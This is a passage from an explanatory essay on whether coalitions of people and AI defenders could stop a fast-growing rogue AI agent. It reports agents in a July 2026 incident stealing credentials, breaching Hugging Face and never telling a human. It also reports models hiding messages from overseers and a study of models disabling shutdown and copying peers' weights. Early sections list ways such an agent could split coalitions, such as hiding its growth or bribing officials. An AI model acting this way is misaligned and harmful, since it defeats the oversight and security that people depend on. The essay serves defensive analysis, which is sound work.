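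Right could answer by offering Left 70, and Strong could raise its bid again. No division of the prize is stable, because any two parties who together get less than 100 could break away and do better. For every pair to get at least 100, the three shares would have to total at least 150, since adding up the pairs counts each share twice, but there is only 100 to share. Game theorists say such a game has an empty core. The winning alliance depends on who can make the last binding offer, which favours a party that can negotiate quickly and with many others at once, as an AI agent might well be able to.

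If Strong is growing, though, Left will have no way to make it hand over the 60 once they have beaten Right, because Left will then face a much stronger partner alone. Suppose Left thinks Strong will keep its word with probability p, and otherwise take everything. The offer is then worth 60p, compared with 50 from Right, so Left should accept only if p is above five sixths. Even an offer of the whole prize is worth only 100p, and Left should refuse it if p is below one half. Right's promise is easier to believe, because Left and Right will still be about equal after Strong is gone, so each will be able to defend its share.

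This is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself to a promise it will later be strong enough to break. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon described it as one reason rational states go to war even though war harms both sides. A declining state may attack a rising one now because the rising state cannot credibly promise to treat it well later. In 2006, Robert Powell traced several kinds of bargaining failure to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power.

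The faster an agent grows, the less a coalition can rely on its promises, so the speed of the shift in power can decide whether a deal is possible. Suppose a coalition has a 70% chance of winning a prize of 100 if it fights now, at a cost of 10, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60. The agent offers 30 now and promises to share the other 70 next year. The coalition ignores the promise and counts only on what it could win by fighting next year, again at a cost of 10. If its chance of winning falls to 60% by then, the deal is worth 30 + 0.6 × 70 − 10 = 62, so the coalition takes it. If its chance falls to 20%, the deal is worth only 30 + 0.2 × 70 − 10 = 34, so the coalition should fight now.

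An agent has several ways around this. It can pay in advance, with money or a valuable invention, and ask only that the other party do nothing for a month. It can hide how fast it is growing, so that its partners believe they could still fight next year. It can bribe a person instead of the institution, because a minister with a new fortune abroad may not care what happens to the ministry. Its promises are also more believable if it will still need its partner later, for instance to run a chip factory that it cannot yet run itself.

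Coalition members can reduce the temptation by agreeing in advance how to share costs and gains, and by compensating any member who would lose much business. They can also make offers public, since Left is less likely to accept a payment if Right will learn of it in time to respond. Some members may be AI systems. Their loyalty raises further questions, but they face the same commitment problem. An AI that helped a stronger one gain power would be no more able than Left to make the stronger party keep its promises afterwards.

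### What history suggests

States have faced similar choices many times. Balance-of-power theory holds that they tend to combine against any state that threatens to dominate them. Most of the evidence for the theory comes from modern Europe, but *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) looked for this tendency outside it. The companion book, *Balance of Power in World History* (2007), presents eight case studies from pre-modern and non-European systems, and balancing worked in some and failed in others. Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that systems of states have no general tendency to return to balance.

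Eight cases cannot give a success rate, particularly when each covers centuries and historians disagree about what counts as balancing. But they show that dominance was common enough to plan for. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a later review of four books on the subject, similarly argues that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory, although a weak version can still be defended.

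The starkest example is ancient China, the subject of the book's chapter *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (2007). The state of Qin conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BC. They had allied against it many times, but Qin had repeatedly broken up their alliances by making separate deals with members. Traditional histories say that Qin bribed the chief minister of Qi, the easternmost rival. Qi stayed out of the war while the other five fell, and surrendered last. Qi's position was much like Left's after taking the 60.

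European states eventually defeated Napoleon, but the earlier coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France failed, and their members often made separate peace deals with France. The allies could lose, recover and try again for more than twenty years, whereas a coalition against an agent that doubled every month might get only one attempt.

Small groups of people seem to have done better. In a 1993 survey of accounts of dozens of small-scale societies, many of them hunter-gatherers, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that members often acted together against anyone who tried to dominate them. They began with criticism and ridicule, and if that failed they ignored the person's orders, moved away, or in extreme cases killed the person. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the rank and file together dominated the would-be leader. His sources describe societies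 in which this restraint was working, so they give less evidence of how often it failed, and chiefs and kings did later come to rule most people.

The comparison with AI is weakest on the conditions that most helped these groups. The strongest hunter was only somewhat stronger than the rest, had to sleep, and could be killed by anyone with a spear. He could not copy himself or become ten times as strong in a season. His neighbours watched him every day and firmly agreed on what counted as bullying, while an AI's opponents might include rival governments that could not agree on whether it was dangerous. A conquered state's people usually survived under their new rulers, so giving in to Qin or Napoleon was less risky than giving in to an AI with unknown aims. This greater risk should make an AI's opponents more willing to fight if they believe its aims are hostile.

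In another way, the AI is in a weaker position than any of these would-be rulers. Qin's armies could live off the land they conquered, but the AI runs on chips and electricity that other people supply, and it may need years to replace those suppliers. A coalition of them could defeat the AI even if it were far smaller and weaker than Lanchester's laws would require. But the AI would also have more reason to bribe these suppliers than any other coalition members.

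## Whether AI defenders would act against another AI

The companies that supply an agent's chips and power can stop supplying it only if they know which customers to cut off, and people may take too long to find out. Hugging Face already needed AI agents to read its intruders' logs, and a larger attack would leave far more to read. A coalition that can respond quickly enough to a fast AI will therefore consist largely of other AI systems, including near-peers, which are only slightly less capable than the strongest one. The coalition will fail if those systems don't report what they find, or if the agent they are watching can offer them something better than the coalition does.

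### Rivals that inform on one another

In a 2023 WIRED essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin proposed setting AIs to watch one another. He argues from history that only competition among powerful people, in arenas such as markets, courts, science and elections, has ever kept them in check. He expects that people will soon be too slow to catch an AI that lies or cheats, but that another AI might. Under his proposal, AIs would compete to detect and denounce other AIs that behave badly, in return for rewards such as memory, processing power or access to physical resources.

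This requires AIs to be separate individuals of roughly equal strength. If one AI can split into thousands of copies, the accuser and the accused may be the same system. Brin would have every AI above a certain ability level keep a "soul kernel" in a specific piece of hardware. A weaker AI would need an AI registered this way to vouch for it. The AI with the kernel could work anywhere, but customers and rivals could contact the kernel to check who they were dealing with, and refuse to do business with any AI that failed the check. He expects such a boycott to spread faster than parliaments can pass laws.

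A boycott would hurt an agent that rents its machines more than one that steals them. The requirement of equal strength is also hard to meet, since only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were nearly equal among those released by July 2026. Rewarding AIs for denouncing others gives them a reason to accuse innocent rivals. A rogue agent might accuse its most capable opponent first, and people would have to work out who was telling the truth. Brin declines to say what kind of court would do this.

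It is also unclear why the AIs would take part. Brin suggests that they might see the benefits of a competitive society for themselves, and that they might want citizenship, though people could hardly grant it to something that copies itself without limit. When he made a similar case years earlier, the futurist Michael Anissimov replied that he was being "somewhat anthropomorphic", according to Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*. An AI might not care about being invited to join a society. Brin also predicts in *AiLIEN MINDS* that if people merely teach AIs ethical values, the AIs will "collude and manipulate for advantage" once they can act for themselves. He ends the 2023 essay by saying that he does not know whether his plan will work, but thinks nothing else can.

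### Drexler's conditions

In 2022, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the narrower argument that nobody had explained why very powerful AIs would inevitably collude. Many researchers had expected such collusion and so dismissed the idea of using several of these AIs to check one another. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his 2025 restatement, Drexler asks what would make collusion "a losing strategy" even for a completely selfish AI.

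Drexler argues that collusion is difficult when many systems would have to take part and any one of them could spoil it. It is more difficult if the systems differ in their training, knowledge and aims, and can communicate only through a few controlled channels. It is also harder if each system makes a single decision without seeing what the others do, and if some of them do not know the circumstances they are in. Without a shared clock, models would also have trouble timing a joint action. Drexler thinks developers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way. For example, they might have several different models propose answers to a question and several others look for mistakes.

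Collusion among AIs is easier to break up when they doubt one another's silence. Suppose a successful plot by twenty AIs would be worth 100 to each of them, but a single report would ruin it. If an AI expects each of the other nineteen to stay silent with a probability of 80%, the chance that all of them do is 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4%. Joining the plot is then worth about 1.4, so a reward of 2 is enough to make reporting it the better choice. But if the AI expects each of the others to stay silent with a probability of 99.9%, joining is worth about 98, and the same reward is far too small.

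Having more AIs does not always make collusion harder. One reader of Drexler's essay pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Each extra member makes a secret plot riskier, because everyone who knows about it must stay silent. Once a plot is in the open, though, it needs only enough members to win, and a larger population offers more recruits.

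Drexler was also writing about systems that answer questions, and he claimed only that people could arrange them to prevent collusion. Defenders fighting an agent across the internet would break several of his conditions, because they would have to communicate with one another, remember earlier events and watch their opponent. His argument fits an earlier step better, in which several separately built models each check the same log for an attack without seeing one another's answers.

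### Shared flaws and common interests

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses "collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. It points out that many proposals for making AI safe, such as having one model search for another's faults, depend on AIs not cooperating. Yet developers build and test their systems in isolation, so they learn little about how the systems would act together.

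One of the survey's examples is German petrol stations, which began to use adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Where two stations competed, adopting it raised their margins by 28%, and the average rise across all markets with more than one station was 9%. The survey presents this as strong evidence that the programs had learned to keep prices high together. The programs were far simpler than today's AI agents, but their owners were rivals, so separate ownership and opposed interests do not guarantee competition. The case also fits Drexler's conditions, because the stations were few, could see one another's prices and competed every day.

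AIs may also be able to conspire without a monitor noticing. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, one language model had to hide a message in ordinary text so that a second model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice it. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 18%, although nobody had trained either to do it. Both are now several generations old. The models did better when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. A monitor from another developer has less in common with the agents it watches, so it may be less inclined to help them, but it may also be worse at spotting their hidden messages.

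Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that if two AIs can each achieve their goals more easily by working together at people's expense, it is rational for them to collude, even if nobody programmed them to. They worry most about copies of one AI, and about an AI and its improved successors, because these are likely to share goals. They add that very advanced AIs might cooperate more easily than people do because they can communicate faster, reason better about one another's choices and perhaps inspect one another's workings. Inspection could weaken the commitment problem, which otherwise makes a growing agent's promises hard to believe, by letting an AI check its partner's plans directly.

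Adding more AI defenders gives less protection when shared training makes them decide alike. Suppose twenty AIs learn of a plot and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If they are copies that always make the same decision, the chance is 80%, however many copies there are. With five models that decide independently and four copies of each, it is about 33%. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that a flaw common to all of today's training methods makes every model stay silent. Then even twenty separately built models that otherwise decide independently would all stay silent about 31% of the time. Such a flaw is plausible because different developers use similar methods and much of the same public text, but nobody knows how likely it is.

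AIs with otherwise different goals could unite around a common interest. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* (If Anyone Builds It) considers people who ask misaligned AIs to help build a superintelligence that will obey people. It compares them to children who ask a city of sociopaths to complete a ritual that will make the children rulers forever. The sociopaths would try hardest to reach a deal among themselves just before the ritual was finished, because that would be their last chance.

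A misaligned defender has its own reasons to stop a single rogue agent that would keep everything for itself, so people can benefit from the rivalry even if the defender isn't loyal to them. The defender has less reason to help if the rogue agent can credibly offer it a share, or if helping people now would leave them strong enough to replace it later. The defender would also be dangerous after the fight, which would probably have given it more access and compute.

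Even loyal AI defenders may not be able to stop an attack in time. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI that secretly prepares a contagious, lethal virus. The defenders might design a vaccine quickly, but trials and manufacturing could still take months or years.

### How the agents behaved in July 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion is the best-documented case of AI agents deciding how to treat one another. OpenAI had meant to isolate the roughly 1,200 agents that used a message board, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About a fifth of the agents on the board were involved in the attack at first, but others quickly joined once one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, though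 some may have taken part only briefly.

Some agents took risks for the group. To learn how their test environment worked, the agents needed volunteers for experiments that could end a volunteer's run or make it fail its own task. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left. One volunteer tried a step that might crash its machine and promised to report back. Its record stops right afterwards, and within minutes other agents warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

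Most of these volunteers were probably giving up less than it seems, because many believed they had already ruined their chances of passing. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Self-interest also explains much of the attack. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and labeled 97 as hoping to learn about or reach the test's scorer, and 21 as mentioning helping other agents or the group. The investigators did not check these labels in detail.

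Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. Agents shared their discoveries even when they had nothing to gain, and often did whatever work the group needed. But they sometimes ignored one another's requests to wait or overwrote one another's work, and one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan.

After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys for checking signatures and sent 429 signed messages. This complicates Brin's proposal, because reliable identities help AIs trust their accomplices as well as hold one another to account.

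Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious. Another carried on but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Agents could also restrain one another, at least over a single step. When one asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the email was never sent. The agent that objected appears to be the one that had found the first working Hugging Face credentials.

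None of the agents told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of these thought reporting was not their job or saw no user they could tell, and none looked for another way to raise the alarm. Some agents took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

About 95% of the agents ran on one research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the count of zero reports from 1,300 agents is closer to one or two observations repeated many times. If the agents had been independent, that count would suggest a true reporting rate below about 0.23%, with 95% confidence. The table compares the agents' situation with Drexler's conditions.

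| What makes collusion harder | The July incident |
|---|---|
| Many systems have to take part | About 1,200 used the board, but smaller groups could act alone |
| One defector can spoil it | A report to staff might have done so, but nobody made one |
| Different training, knowledge and aims | Two models from one developer, with the same kind of task |
| Few channels of communication | OpenAI intended this, but the agents built their own board |
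| Single decisions that others cannot see | Many agents ran for days and read one another's posts |
| No shared knowledge of the situation | Agents pooled their notes and had read the same paper about the test |

The incident does not refute Drexler, because most of his conditions were missing. But it shows that a condition can fail without anyone noticing, since OpenAI believed it had isolated these agents. The agents also had little reason to turn on one another. They had the same goal, and one agent's passing score did not disadvantage the others. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which may be why the agents treated requests on the board as instructions. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how separately trained rivals would behave.

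It is stronger evidence against letting a company's models guard one another. When the investigators used Sol to read the transcripts, it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given the change a harmless-sounding label. Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Prompting or poor judgement may explain this just as well as sympathy between models, but the account would have misled a defender who relied on it, whatever the cause. Hugging Face did better with GLM-5.2, a model from an unrelated Chinese company. That is encouraging, but GLM-5.2 only read logs after the event, when no attacker could have offered it a deal.

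### Testing rivals against one another

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers. It found that every model sometimes acted to protect another model, even when this conflicted with its assigned goal. The models introduced deliberate errors, disabled shutdown processes and copied another model's weights elsewhere. Song told Fortune that the prompts had not mentioned protecting peers (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

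This makes a flaw shared across developers more plausible. The models protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, though less strongly than cooperative ones. But an uncooperative peer is different from a rival whose success would defeat the model's own aims, and a coalition would mostly need its AIs to act against such rivals.

Bengio and colleagues call for research on AIs with conflicting goals, and one experiment would directly test whether agents would act against another AI. Researchers would put agents from different developers in the same simulated network and give them goals that cannot all be achieved. One agent would start to do something forbidden, such as copying itself to outside machines, and could ask the others for help or offer them a share of what it gained. The others would have a working way to report it to a person and would know that reporting was part of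 their job. The July agents apparently had neither, which may partly explain why they stayed silent, and developers could easily provide both.

The comparison needs four groups, one for each combination of same or different developers and shared or conflicting goals. Otherwise researchers could not tell whether separate training or conflicting goals had made the difference. Some runs should contain only harmless agents, because a defender that reports every agent does not help identify a dangerous one. If the true reporting rate were 5%, researchers would need at least 59 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one report, and many more to compare the groups. They would also have to make the network realistic enough that the agents did not behave well just because they recognised a test.

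If AI agents reported rivals with conflicting goals but protected agents that shared their goals, coalitions would have reason to recruit AIs from competing developers and keep their tasks separate. If they stayed silent even about rivals that threatened their goals, it would be safer to ask AI defenders only narrow questions and let people or automatic rules decide whether to cut off an agent.

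## Strengthening defences before an agent escapes

Even if nobody can be sure that AI defenders would report an intruder, people can make its targets harder to attack. Security engineers call this hardening, and it covers anything from fixing software flaws to filtering the air in public buildings. It can work against an agent that nobody has noticed yet.

### How hardening buys time

The agent in the timing model's first example, which doubled relative to its opponents every month, caught up in about 6.6 months. If their defences are so good that it needs four times their strength to win, it needs two more doublings, or about 8.6 months in all. If hardening multiplies the strength the agent needs by h, the time becomes

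T = ln(hC/A) / (a − c).

As with earlier detection, each doubling adds only one month. Hardening adds more time when it also slows the agent's growth, for instance by leaving it fewer machines that are easy to break into.

Strong defences might also deter an agent from attacking. Bengio and colleagues compare a deal between people and a self-preserving AI to peace between two nuclear powers, which lasts because each knows the other could destroy it. Strengthening defences keeps the outcome of an attack uncertain for longer, which gives the AI more reason to keep the deal. But an agent that sees defences improving may attack before they are finished.

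### Buterin's reply to "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published "AI 2027", a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In its darker ending, the leading American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent, and an AI named Consensus-1 ends up controlling the world. In mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors.

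Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that July in an essay, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted and answered point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but his main objection was to the ending. In his view, the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they are. Yet even in the dark ending, cures for cancer and ageing exist by 2029. He asked what would happen if both sides had such technology.

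Bengio and colleagues are less hopeful. They argue that some attacks, such as a secretly prepared virus, favour the attacker so strongly that friendly AIs would not guarantee safety. Which view is right depends on the kind of attack.

**Biological attack.** Buterin proposes cleaning indoor air with filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light. He also wants sensors that detect unknown viruses in the environment and let people learn within hours that they are infected, and better ways to strengthen the immune system. He guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission fourfold, early warning threefold and stronger immunity 1.5-fold. Combined, these make an 18-fold cut, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

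Without immunity or precautions, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut in transmission would lower that to between 0.7 and 1, so outbreaks would die out or barely continue. A tenfold cut would leave it above 1, and the disease would still spread. The three effects may overlap, since a person already isolating at home gains less from filters at the office. Slowing the spread also would not protect people whom an attacker infects directly.

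These defences would answer part of Bengio and colleagues' concern, because people can install air filters without waiting for a vaccine trial. Installing them everywhere beforehand would be difficult. Buterin replies that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with lamps and filters. One reader guessed that less than 1% of people would be prepared, and that the AI would use several kinds of attack at once. Buterin concedes that his measures do not cover tiny killer drones or mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. He claims only a high chance that an attack would partly fail, which he thinks would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

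**Hacking.** Buterin expects defenders to win in the end. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws, but if everyone had one, developers would use it to fix their own code before release. They could also use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. He expects some bugs to survive because people struggle to specify what they want and will tolerate flaws in unimportant software. He thinks neither reason applies to keeping an attacker from taking control of "the thing keeping us alive". He argues that if a hundred million superintelligent copies could not write secure code for that, superintelligence would be weaker than the scenario assumes.

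Buterin's evidence, compiled by an AI research tool, is that the best code has had fewer bugs per thousand lines over time. This is weak support, since a tenfold drop in the bug rate leaves just as many bugs if programs become ten times as long. His stronger argument is that a fixed program has a finite number of flaws, so defenders could eventually remove them all. But even perfect code would accept a stolen password, and the agents at Hugging Face had many of them. Buterin also wants chips that their owners can check for tampering.

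**Persuasion.** An AI might not have to defeat any defences if it could persuade people that none were needed. Buterin proposes giving people an AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that scans messages on the device. A superintelligent AI would then have to persuade people who have the help of a slightly less superintelligent one. Since few people could adopt such tools in time, he would start with politicians, officials and programmers, many of whom already consult several AIs. He also thinks a fragmented internet is harder to dominate.

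Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI should keep up, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. His example shows that defenders may not build a tool even when they could. Kokotajlo objected that nobody in the scenario has a trustworthy analyst to offer. OpenBrain's only close rival is DeepCent, whose AIs are also misaligned, and American leaders would not trust DeepCent anyway.

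**Armed force.** Kokotajlo accepted that careful preparation could foil a sudden attack, and felt that real events would be messier than his scenario. But a country that survives the first day could still lose the war. France, he wrote, might make its power grid impossible to hack and still have to face an army of robots built in the United States and China. Buterin proposes keeping control of physical security divided among many parties, so that no single AI runs every army and police force.

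### Who would build the defences

The AI researcher Abram Demski raised the most serious objection to Buterin's plan. In the scenario, AIs develop all the defensive technology, and the best AIs are allied with one another. They could fail to invent an air filter or virus sensor that would hinder them, or supply a poor version. Demski thought the plan needed a world with many more independent powers. Even hundreds of AI companies might not be independent enough, because they would train their models in such similar ways.

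Tom Davidson, another researcher, doubted that AIs could withhold inventions so easily. He suggested asking an AI for the 50 most promising defences while human experts separately wrote their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, developers would have some evidence that it was holding back, and could train it not to.

Kokotajlo replied that an AI could fund many impressive defences and neglect only those that would stop it. People would disagree about which ones mattered, so the gaps would prove nothing. He compared this to OpenAI, which could do far more to prevent a concentration of power but whose failure to do so has not convinced the public that it is dangerous. Lukas Finnveden objected that a company has far more control over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter if the whole company distrusted its AI, but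 he had imagined leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior employees. Davidson's test is easy enough to be worth running, but it works only where experts can still recognise a good idea that the AI has left out.

Kokotajlo and Buterin disagree more about whether strong AIs will stay divided than about technology. Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly superintelligence at a rival company could deploy countermeasures quickly enough. He doesn't expect one to exist, because he thinks the leaders will merge with their competitors, buy them or drive them out of business. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would still need a trustworthy AI. He expects making an AI trustworthy to take a company more than three months. On Epoch AI's scores for July 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI were within three months of each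 other.

Davidson thought a friendly AI six months behind could still act in time, since building factories and replacing infrastructure takes years. Whether a lead widens depends on how AIs grow. Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that if all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative power stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens, and in the worst case one discovery puts whoever has it far ahead of everyone else.

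Buterin therefore wants to prevent any single AI from getting far ahead. He supports slowing down superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on advanced chips, but worries that militaries would demand an exemption for their projects. He is wary of calls to beat China and of blanket opposition to open models, because he thinks defence fails when one party is far ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo agreed with both warnings. But sharing models also helps attackers, and one reader pointed out that people already strip the safeguards from open models.

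Buterin and Kokotajlo differed on one recommendation. Buterin would rather strengthen the defences of potential victims ("armor the sheep") than hunt attackers, because a powerful AI could take over any system built to watch and punish everyone. Kokotajlo answered that such defences are not always possible, and that societies catch murderers because nobody can make every citizen impossible to kill.

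### Finding and fixing flaws in 2026

Software is the one area where people can already check Buterin's prediction. AI has become very good at finding flaws in software, but fixing them has been much slower. On CyberGym, which tests how well AI finds flaws, the share that language models found rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

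In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its strongest models to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and reports what it finds to the maintainers, many of them volunteers. It records the results in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a count by the security firm VulnCheck, which found that in early November the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers.

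Anthropic's own total is higher. Cornelißen (2026) found in *Glasswing* that Anthropic counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, but only 217 of them are labelled "fixed" in the ledger. The table uses Anthropic's totals. The earlier total comes from a message preserved by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, and the later one from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

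| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that maintainers had patched doubled in just over five months, but the backlog tripled. Anthropic's total number of reports rose by between six and seven for every additional patch.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports less progress, with only 15 more fixes between September and November. This count again relies on the ledger's labels. By Anthropic's count, maintainers added about 208 patches over the same two months to the 421 its dashboard showed in early September (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). VulnCheck also sells data on vulnerabilities, as Cornelißen points out.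 Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products. There may be many of these, since Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

Many of the reported flaws may also be minor or imaginary. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without a check by an outside firm. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 such reports by early November. He rejected 19 and rated the other six low severity. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. VulnCheck had seen attackers use two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic.

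The backlog shows a problem with Buterin's argument, even though it doesn't mean that attackers have 4,458 ways into the world's computers. A person still has to confirm each flaw, write a repair that breaks nothing else and release it, and then users have to install it. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, and it blamed a shortage of human reviewers. An attacker can skip nearly all of this work and needs only one unrepaired flaw. Keeping the flaws secret gives limited protection in the meantime, because others can find them too. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

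AI could remove this bottleneck if it wrote reliable repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complex flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program worked. Both models had a low success rate, often closing only some of the routes or adding code that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The researchers concluded that highly automated repair was more likely to do harm than to fix a flaw. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine bugs, and stronger models have come out since, so this limit may not last.

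On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others published an open letter warning of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". They thought organisations had only months to prepare, according to an Axios report excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories asked every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, security companies to make AI defences usable by hospitals and water plants, and governments to share intelligence and pay for defence. They also asked AI developers to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, which would have helped Hugging Face's investigators in July. Some signatories would profit from more spending on security, but they also know a great deal about what their unreleased models can do.

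The kind of threat could also change. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) asks why hacking has rarely had the broad, lasting effects that strategists predicted. He argues that attackers could not reliably predict what an operation would do, were hindered by secrecy rules, and had too few experts to mount sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to ease all three problems, but mainly the shortage of experts. A rogue agent would have no secrecy rules to follow and could copy its own expertise. Its main remaining difficulty would be predicting what an attack would do, so defenders would benefit from systems that are hard to study from outside and that fail in small, separate pieces.

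### Security built on physical limits

Patching may never catch up with an attacker that finds flaws faster than people can repair them, but some defences do not depend on outsmarting the attacker. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise their 2025 RAND proposal to base security on limits in computation, information theory and physics that would bind even a superintelligence. They present this as a hypothesis to test, and they expect it to delay and expose attacks but not to make any system invulnerable.

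In one example, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, they add defences. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment so that no radio signals escape, and adopt encryption meant to resist quantum computers. This encryption still depends on mathematical problems being hard, which nobody has proved. Finally, they use a one-time pad.

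A one-time pad is a secret list of random digits as long as the message. If Alice's message digit is 3 and the pad digit is 8, she adds them to get 11 and sends the last digit, 1. AIvan sees the 1, but the message digit could be 1 with a pad digit of 0, or 2 with a 9, or any other digit with its matching pad digit. All ten pad digits are equally likely, so for any message M and encrypted text C,

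P(M | C) = P(M).

AIvan can learn nothing about the message from the encrypted text, however intelligent AIvan is. The proof holds only if the pad is truly random and stays secret, and Alice and Bob never reuse it. They also need a separate check for tampering, since AIvan could change the message without reading it. Carrying pads by hand would be impractical for ordinary internet traffic, but might work for a few vital messages, such as an order to disconnect a data centre.

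Physical limits can also slow theft. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the only connection out of the building carries one megabit a second, copying them takes about 93 days. Even a very capable agent cannot make the connection faster, although it might compress the weights or find another way out. A slow connection does little to protect a password, which an agent could send in a fraction of a second.

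An attacker that cannot break the cryptography may try to persuade the people who hold the keys. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposure, so several people should have to approve any dangerous step. If an AI has a 30% chance of persuading each of five people independently, it has about a 0.24% chance of persuading all five, and any one of them might report the attempt. As with AI defenders, much of this protection disappears if the same trick, such as a convincing fake emergency, works on everyone.

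*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND proposal, objects that human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, for instance, reached computers not connected to the internet. RAND's approach also requires repeated security reviews, which could take years, far too long for a fast takeoff. The commentary lists nuclear weapons, water supplies, power stations and self-driving cars among the many things an AI might turn against people, and argues that people probably could not put layers of human guards around them all. An AI might not even need to break into any of these systems if it invented a new kind of weapon.

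The commentary still supports trying to harden defences because, unlike making one company's AI safe, this would protect people from every developer's AI and from human misuse. It suggests giving fewer people access to the most dangerous weapons and to the controls of vital infrastructure, and requiring more of them to agree before anyone can use either.

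## Stopping agents that have already spread

Once copies of an agent are running on machines with many owners, switching off one machine or repairing one flaw will not stop them. Defenders have to remove copies faster than the remaining ones can set up more. If defenders keep that up, the agent dies out, even if no single sweep finds every copy.

### When a population of agents grows

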